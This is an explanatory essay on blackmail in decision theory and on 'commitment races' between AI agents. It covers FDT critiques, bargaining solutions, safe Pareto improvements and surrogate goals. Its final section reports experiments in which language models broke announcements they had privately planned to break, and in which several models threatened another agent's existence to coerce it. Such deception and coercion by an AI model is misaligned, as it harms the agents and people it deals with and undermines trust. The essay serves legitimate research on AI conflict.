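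In Mechanical Blackmail, the blackmailer stands to lose 1,000 times what she can gain, so a victim can make the scheme unprofitable by randomly refusing slightly more than one time in 1,000. Each threat then costs the victim about $2,000 on average, compared with $1,000,000 if the victim always refuses. But this works only if the blackmailer can't predict when the victim will refuse. If she can, she will make the threat only when the victim is going to pay.

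The victim also needs to know what the threatener stands to gain or lose. Samin advises a victim who has no idea not to give in at all, which leads to the same losses as always refusing. Nobody has yet derived the rule from UDT or FDT. Yudkowsky offers it as an example of how a correct theory should behave, and admits that he doesn't know how to derive it from first principles.

### When the threat has already arrived

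Academic philosophers have mostly objected to what these theories require of the few people who are threatened anyway. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz (2018) imagines someone who has committed an indiscretion that would ruin them if exposed. They can prevent this by paying a blackmailer $1, once, and they are certain that nothing similar will ever happen to them again. Under FDT, they should refuse, because people who would refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal, calls this insane because the blackmail has already happened: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

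William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) describes a case called Bomb, in which the last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box is free but contains a bomb that will burn the person to death. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because she predicted that the person would choose the right-hand box, and she is wrong only once in a trillion trillion predictions. FDT recommends the left-hand box, because someone who would take it almost always finds no bomb there and saves $100. MacAskill thinks that any acceptable theory must respect a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that when you know for certain what each option will bring, you should choose the best one.

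Abram Demski, who works on theories of this kind, replied in a comment on MacAskill's critique that the case is not really one of certainty. Because the problem specifies a failure rate, it also includes all the other ways things could have gone. Demski thinks anyone who poses a decision problem should say how agents come to face it, and then judge them by how well they do across all the resulting cases. By that standard, agents who would take the left-hand box do better, unless they value their lives at more than $100 trillion trillion.

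MacAskill finds this standard unconvincing. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but then tasted both and preferred hummus. You should obviously choose hummus, even though your earlier beliefs favoured avocado. Demski answers that UDT agrees, because the policy that looked best beforehand was to eat whichever you turned out to like. UDT agents use what they learn, and they depart from ordinary reasoning only where, as in Bomb, their response to a situation affects how likely they were to be in it.

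*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) argues that once a predictor acts on what someone would do in a situation that may never arise, the two are playing a game. On this view, if the situation does arise, following FDT looks irrational for the same reason that refusing to pay a blackmailer does. A critic who would pay the blackmailer can accept this explanation of why FDT's verdicts look strange without changing their mind.

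Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that FDT agents end up better off. Schwarz replies that this depends on which outcomes one compares. Among people who have already received the blackmailer's letter, those who pay do far better. Over a lifetime, refusers may do better because they get fewer letters, but that depends on the world they live in, and someone could equally reward CDT agents and punish FDT agents. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases as unfair because they count only problems in which the outcome depends on what the agent does in the dilemma at hand. They concede that they have no precise definition of fairness.

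Schwarz would instead get the protection by giving a CDT agent some pride. An agent that would rather ruin itself and the blackmailer than submit will refuse to pay, and blackmailers will learn to avoid it. This proposal resembles MacIntosh's case of a leader who changes her desires before making a threat, and it needs no new theory of rational choice.

MacAskill also objects that FDT's advice depends on how the threatener predicts her victims' behaviour. Suppose that a blackmailer has no model of anyone's reasoning, but has noticed that Scots usually refuse to pay and the English usually pay, so she chooses her victims by accent. On the most natural reading of FDT, an English agent should pay, because the agent's decision does not affect this statistical correlation. FDT thus protects its followers against blackmailers who model how they decide, but perhaps not against those who rely on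 cruder signs. MacAskill adds that there may be no fact about whether two physical systems are running the same algorithm, in which case it is unclear which blackmailers an FDT agent should refuse.

### Commitment instead of choice

MacAskill's own view is close to Parfit's verdict on the threat-ignorer, that it may be best to be someone who refuses blackmailers even though each refusal is irrational. Schwarz draws a similar distinction in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* (2022). He accepts that people who can bind themselves in advance should sometimes do so. But someone who has bound herself only carries out the plan and decides nothing, like Gauthier's toxin drinker strapped to the couch.

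*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) tries to use this distinction to reconcile the two sides. It suggests that UDT and FDT describe what it would be good to have committed oneself to, rather than what it is rational to choose. It proposes that readers commit now to acting, from then on, as it would have been best to precommit to act. Anyone who does this will refuse the blackmailer and take the left-hand box in Bomb, as FDT recommends, but can still agree with Schwarz that the act itself is irrational. They also need not believe that their choice determines what a dead predictor did.

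This makes FDT easier to accept as advice about what sort of agent to be or to build. It leaves open whether a person can make such a commitment just by resolving to, and the essay treats whether anyone could keep it with a bomb in front of them as an empirical question. Its author doesn't think the reading ultimately works, and offers it mainly to persuade people who find FDT absurd. Wei Dai objected in the comments that the reading gives up too much. He still hopes for an account of rationality on which people should always do what is rational. Until someone rules out such an account, he doesn't want to concede that people should force their future selves to be irrational.

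Another commenter wondered whether they had just committed themselves to demanding $9 in every $10 ultimatum game. That commitment would benefit them if the other player hadn't made the same one.

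## Commitment races between AI agents

A player has reason to commit early when the commitment helps only if the other player hasn't made the same one. In 1960, Kahn predicted that if the United States had a Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine to enforce its list of forbidden acts, the Soviets would rush to build their own, and there would be "a rather hectic race" to publish a list first. The two lists would almost certainly conflict, because paragraph one of each would probably forbid the other side to build a Doomsday Machine.

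Publishing first matters because a government that reads its rival's list before it has its own machine can still back down. If both governments switch on their machines before either has heard of the other's, each has already broken the other's first rule. Kahn thought neither country would build one, mainly because both had a lot to lose and were reluctant to risk it. His reasoning is less reassuring for an agent that has little to lose or can bind itself by changing its own code.

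### Kokotajlo's argument

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that AI agents could end up in a race like this. His argument is about "consequentialists", which he defines more narrowly than most philosophers do, as agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions and don't care how their present options came about. If somebody has maliciously left such an agent with only bad options, it picks the least bad one.

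Consequentialists are both bullies and cowards. They will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and they will usually give in to a credible threat themselves. Concern for reputation often hides their cowardice. A consequentialist child won't hand over his lunch money if he thinks that it will bring more bullies tomorrow. But when the stakes are high enough, or nobody else is watching, he does better by submitting.

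Among such agents, whoever commits first has a huge advantage. If one driver in Samin's game of Chicken throws his steering wheel out the window, the other has to choose between −1 for swerving and −100 for crashing, so she swerves.

An agent commits "first" here if it commits before learning of the other's commitment, regardless of which commitment was made earlier. In a game of Chicken, a driver who throws out her steering wheel a minute after her opponent did, but without having seen him do it, has not given in to him. Agents can also learn about each other by reasoning. If one AI can work out what another will do, or run a copy of it, it may discover the other's commitment long before they meet. The longer an agent thinks, the more likely it is to discover such a commitment, so it has a reason to commit before it has thought very much.

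Becoming updateless is an extreme case, because the agent commits all at once to a response to every situation it might face. Its policy will be to make demands if it believes at that moment that others will give in, and to submit if it believes they have already committed to demands of their own. A commenter on the essay suggested that an updateless agent need not hurry, because it can wait until it is threatened and then ask what it would have committed to if it had considered the matter earlier with its present intelligence. Kokotajlo answered that this is hard to define. The agent's present intelligence includes what it has learned since, including that such threats occur, and nobody has found a good way to decide which parts to leave out.

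Agents that commit in ignorance of each other can lock in an outcome that is terrible for both, like two drivers who throw out their steering wheels at the same moment. How tempting it is to commit depends on what each expects the other to do. Suppose a driver could wait and look. She would get −1 if her opponent had thrown out his wheel, and an average of 2 if he hadn't, because they could then toss a coin to decide who swerves. If she throws out her own wheel without looking, she gets 5 if he can still swerve and −100 if he can't. With these payoffs, the gamble is worthwhile only if she puts the chance that he is doing the same below one in 34, or about 3%. If the payoff for a crash were −10, the limit would be one in four. Two drivers with accurate beliefs would therefore rarely crash, but two who each wrongly put the chance below the limit would crash every time.

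Kokotajlo doesn't think foreseeing this problem helps much. All the agents would benefit if everyone learned more before committing, but each benefits from committing a little sooner than the rest, so they may bind themselves while they are still too ignorant to do it well. He gives several reasons to expect this to be worse among AIs than among people. People can rarely bind themselves for life just by deciding to, while an AI might only have to alter its code, and may find it easier to prove that it has done so. Some AIs will be hard to retaliate against, and reputation may restrain them less if their threats are devastating enough.

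*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives a reason why people might delegate such decisions to AIs. A commitment may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, so people who want others to believe their commitments have an incentive to delegate. The report also points out that letting AI agents make commitments, which seems a natural way to help them trust each other, also lets them make credible threats.

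Kokotajlo described his claims as vaguely stated and weakly held, and he did not say that disaster was likely. He said that when he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and that he was later glad he had no way to make the resolution binding.

### Two AIs that refuse to be bullied

Even a commitment that seems defensive and reasonable, such as a commitment to punish bullies, can go wrong. In Kokotajlo's main example, two AIs think about game theory for a while, and each modifies itself to resist and heavily punish bullying. When they meet years later, they have different ideas of what bullying is. One thinks it means demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, and the other thinks it means demanding more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would.

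The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are standard rules for dividing the gains from a deal. The Nash solution picks the outcome that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get with no deal. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain, and makes that fraction as large as possible.

Suppose that A and B both get 0 if they fail to agree, and that the possible deals are the points in the area with corners (0, 0), (0, 10), (5, 10) and (10, 0), where A's payoff comes first. B can get 10 as long as A takes no more than 5. Beyond that point, each extra unit for A lowers B's payoff by two, so B gets 20 − 2*a* when A gets *a*. The product *a*(20 − 2*a*) is largest at *a* = 5, so the Nash solution is (5, 10). Each side could get at most 10, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives them equal amounts, and solving *a* = 20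 − 2*a* gives about 6.67 each.

| Rule | A gets | B gets | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 6.67 | 6.67 | 44.4 |

If A has committed to the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and B to the Nash rule, A demands 6.67 and B demands 10. Both demands can't be met, because B can get at most 6.67 if A gets 6.67. Each regards the other as a bully, since B demands 3.33 too much by A's rule and A demands 1.67 too much by B's. They both carry out their punishments, although both would have done far better under either rule than in a fight.

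Neither AI has made an obvious mistake. B can argue that deals giving A more than 5 are irrelevant because nobody is proposing to pick the ones near A's maximum, while A can argue that those deals show how much it is giving up. The clash also depends on each AI favouring the rule that suits it. If they swapped rules, A would ask for 5 and B for 6.67, with something left over.

### Would capable agents race?

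Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents who behave foolishly when they meet someone who seems committed. A sensible agent uses probabilistic refusal, so nobody gains by committing early to an unfair demand. With the two AIs above, A would accept B's demand slightly less than two times in three, and B would accept A's slightly less than three times in four, so they would still fail to reach a deal about a third of the time if B insisted and a quarter of the time if A did.

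Kokotajlo agreed that agents who deserve to be called rational would probably handle these situations well. By his definition, someone who refuses in this way isn't a consequentialist. He worries about the AIs that people will actually build. Most standard accounts of rationality are consequentialist in his sense, and engineers might design an AI to follow one of them. An AI might also learn consequentialist habits early in its training, because they work well enough when it acts alone. It could then already be in a commitment race by the time it can make itself wiser.

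Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, is less sure that a solution exists even in theory. He has thought about the problem on and off since 2009, and says that everybody working on it seems to have got stuck in about the same place. Yudkowsky has described what he would do in one game, but Dai doesn't know how to turn that into a general decision theory. He thinks the right answer may be for everyone to try to win the race as cleverly as they can, perhaps with some trading and cooperation.

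Yudkowsky refuses unfair demands so that the other player has an incentive to be fair. Martín Soto, another researcher on these problems, objects that the other player could apply the same reasoning to Yudkowsky, punishing him according to how far his idea of fairness differs from theirs, to give him an incentive to adopt their idea. Soto sees no reason why all very capable agents would settle this the same way. A new AI that believes most others are predicting it and adapting to it has good reason to be stubborn.

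Yudkowsky replied that sufficiently smart agents won't reward attempts to outmanoeuvre them. If someone foolishly insists on $9 out of $10, he said, the other agent refuses and the person who insisted gets nothing. Soto pointed out that the agent who refuses also loses the $1. He added that refusing to reward such attempts is itself an idea of fairness, which other agents may not share.

Anthony DiGiovanni, who researches conflict between AIs at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that refusing to be exploited protects an agent if would-be exploiters adapt to the refusal. But they may refuse to adapt for the same reason the agent refuses to give in, which is that an agent known to compromise loses bargaining power. An agent that then carries out a pointless threat isn't necessarily stupid, because it may be keeping a commitment that looked good when it made it.

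This seems to be the strongest reply to Yudkowsky because it doesn't assume that anyone reasons badly. Both AIs in the bargaining example could use his method and still lose a lot, and they could lose everything if they had adopted harsher punishments. Nobody in the dispute has a good way of estimating how often capable agents would end up in that position.

Kokotajlo has become more hopeful. He now thinks that agents who understand the problem tend to move away from consequentialism, because consequentialists invite threats. Realistic agents also rarely start out as consequentialists. People have inherited defences against exploitation from evolution and culture, and AIs may learn some of these from people. Once many agents have such defences, bullying mostly leads to damaging fights or to everybody else ganging up on the bully. He compares this to kidnapping, which is uncommon in most countries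 because governments suppress it, even though most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love. He expects AIs to handle such threats better than humans do, but still considers the risk unacceptably high.

Dai doubts this. Humans often give in to threats, and AIs that learn from humans or defer to them might be no better at resisting. He also thinks exploitation could become much worse. Human exploiters have to keep their victims alive and reasonably content if they want their labour. A future exploiter could demand that its victims build an AI that serves it, and then let that AI take over.

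### Refusing to look

A commitment achieves nothing if the other side doesn't know about it, so an agent can defend itself by refusing to learn what others have committed to. In Chicken, a driver who wears a blindfold can't see her opponent throw out his steering wheel, so he gains nothing by doing it. Kokotajlo replies that wearing a blindfold is also a commitment, because the driver binds herself to act on what she already believes and hopes her opponent will notice and adapt. If both drivers wear blindfolds and each expects the other to swerve, they crash.

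*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an essay from April 2025, develops the same idea into a fuller solution. It argues that an agent doesn't need to rush, because it only has to commit before it looks at the other's commitment, and it can think as long as it likes before looking. Each agent then has to guess what the other will accept, and a sensible agent will choose something close to an even split.

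The essay also proposes a way to keep small errors from becoming disasters. Two agents are dividing a pie, and each has committed to taking 51%. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus another half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Those further losses trigger more punishment, but in shrinking amounts, and both agents end up with 47%. The overlap of two points has destroyed six points of pie. Larger overlaps destroy much more. Under the same rule, two agents who each demanded 60% would end up with 20% each, and two who each demanded two thirds would end up with nothing.

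Its author soon found a flaw that might be fatal. Suppose an agent makes an exception to its commitment and yields to anyone who issued an ultimatum without knowing about the exception. This seems harmless, because the exception can't have encouraged anyone who didn't know about it, and yielding to them avoids a fight. But if such exceptions are common, agents that rush to issue ultimatums before learning about them will win, which restarts the commitment race.

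### Conditional commitments and waiting periods

Another remedy is to make commitments depend on what others have committed to. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) illustrates the benefit with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Neither player can bring about mutual cooperation by committing to cooperate unconditionally, because the other would then defect. If each commits to cooperating on condition that the other does too, mutual cooperation becomes stable.

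It is hard to escape a commitment race by making the commitments conditional. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published in April 2026, describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. Verifying what the other has done takes time, so both may lock in the demand before either finds out. Each could add a clause that drops the demand if the other has made an incompatible one. But an AI has a reason to leave the clause out if it thinks its rival might see it and demand more, knowing that the AI will back down.

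Kokotajlo suggests that an AI could keep learning about the world but avoid thinking in detail about what hostile agents might commit to until it had found a bargaining method with good properties. This would let it become wiser without exposing itself to threats it had only imagined. However, it would have to notice which thoughts to avoid, and it couldn't avoid learning about a rival that sent it a message.

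A third approach, the "boomerang" protocol, changes the rules for making commitments. Agents register their commitments with a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, and no commitment becomes binding until a fixed period has passed. Before the period ends, each agent submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its commitment, and the system opens these decisions afterwards. An agent may make its decision depend on that of an agent that committed earlier, but not on that of an agent that committed later.

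Suppose the period is one minute, and Alice commits to driving straight one second into the race. Bob doesn't notice, and makes the same commitment a second later. In ordinary Chicken, they would now certainly crash. Here, Bob can submit a decision to withdraw his commitment unless Alice withdraws hers. Alice submits a decision to keep hers, so Bob swerves. The delay also gives them time to look for a better outcome, and a further rule lets Alice withdraw on condition that Bob keeps a new promise. In one version of the game, Bob gets −20 for swerving and Alice gets 10. If they both stop instead, and Bob pays Alice a little and admits that she is the braver driver, he gets −1 and she gets 11.

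The protocol still rewards whoever registers first, and Bob could drive straight anyway, hoping Alice will lose her nerve. Its biggest weakness is that it only works if every agent uses it. An agent can bind itself immediately somewhere else, unless the others can make that difficult or expensive. The sealing can also fail, because an agent could announce its decision and have a trusted third party submit it.

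### Making conflict less destructive

A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves no party worse off than their original way of bargaining would have, whatever its outcome. It doesn't require agents to agree on what is fair or to stop making incompatible demands. In DiGiovanni's example, two AIs, A and B, negotiate over the values of a more powerful successor, and each submits a program to bargain on its behalf. A's program demands half the influence over those values, whatever happens. B's demands 80% and triggers a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands are incompatible, so the device goes off.

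Now suppose that each AI adds a clause to its program that applies only if the other's program has a similar clause. They make the same demands as before, but if they can't agree, both propose to fight for control without doomsday devices. Since the proposals match, they fight that way. Both prefer this conflict to the destruction of everything, and neither has had to lower its demands.

A surrogate goal redirects threats away from what an agent values. The agent builds a successor that cares slightly more about something new and otherwise unimportant than about the agent's own values. If the successor gives in just as readily to threats against the new goal, a blackmailer does slightly better by targeting that goal. Carrying out such a threat doesn't damage anything the original agent cared about.

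Agents may be hard to persuade to accept such arrangements. B might demand 90% instead of 80% once it knows that failure will no longer mean doomsday, much as people with insurance may take more risks. A would foresee this and refuse to take part. A could instead agree on the condition that B's demands stay the same, but B might then opt out and bargain harder against anyone willing to join. The two might also insist on different improvements, which would bring back the original bargaining problem.

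In 2024 DiGiovanni and colleagues found conditions under which each agent would choose to take part and none would end up worse off than if it had given in completely. The agents must commit independently of one another, have suitable beliefs about those that opt out, and be able to check how each other's programs would have responded to different commitments. The first condition excludes the defining feature of a commitment race, which is that one agent may try to influence another by committing early. DiGiovanni thinks the result probably doesn't depend on this condition, but hasn't yet checked carefully. The third condition is demanding because those different commitments were never made. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies improvements that rely on promises anyone can check afterwards by watching what the players do, such as a promise not to use a certain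 weapon.

Hasty commitments could also rule out these arrangements before anyone has considered them. DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. The rule is sensible, but if a war between AIs had killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests allowing an exception for that case.

### Experiments with language models

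No published experiment seems to have put AI agents in a true commitment race, in which each can bind itself irrevocably before seeing whether the other has. Two experiments from 2026 tested parts of the problem.

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three leading language models play six games over ten rounds, in groups of the same model and in mixed groups. In each round, a model planned in private, announced a move to the others, and then acted. When models broke their word, they had usually planned to. In the conditions with the most deception, the private plan already contradicted more than 90% of the broken announcements. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and almost never keep its word in another. Some models treated announcements as binding while others treated them as non-binding, and the resulting gaps in payoffs appeared in the first round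 and lasted through all ten. Nothing held the models to their announcements, so the experiment shows only that models from different developers can misread each other's commitments.

The other experiment, on threats, had six models each play an office worker who needed a small piece of work from another AI agent, called Atlas, which always politely refused. Each model went through ten tasks three times, and could send Atlas more messages, report failure or claim success. Although nobody told the models to apply pressure, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro threatened Atlas's existence in 89 of 120 conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 did so once in 60, in a later repeat of the test. In a version that hid the scale used to measure pressure, calling the model a manager instead of a coordinator raised the first four models' count of such threats from 109 to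 166 in 240 conversations. An instruction not to coerce Atlas eliminated these threats.

These models were willing to make threats, but the experiment didn't test whether they would carry them out. In the scenario, Atlas would be decommissioned if it failed to do the work, so some of the messages may have been closer to what Schelling called warnings. Atlas refused every time, so the experiment gave the models no evidence about whether threatening it would work.

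The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) describes early work on a test closer to Kokotajlo's concern. The test checks whether models are willing to make commitments that would unwisely rule out safe Pareto improvements later. The organisation has very few people working on this. DiGiovanni reports that the models he has tried mostly reason poorly about such improvements, even when he gives them plenty of background.
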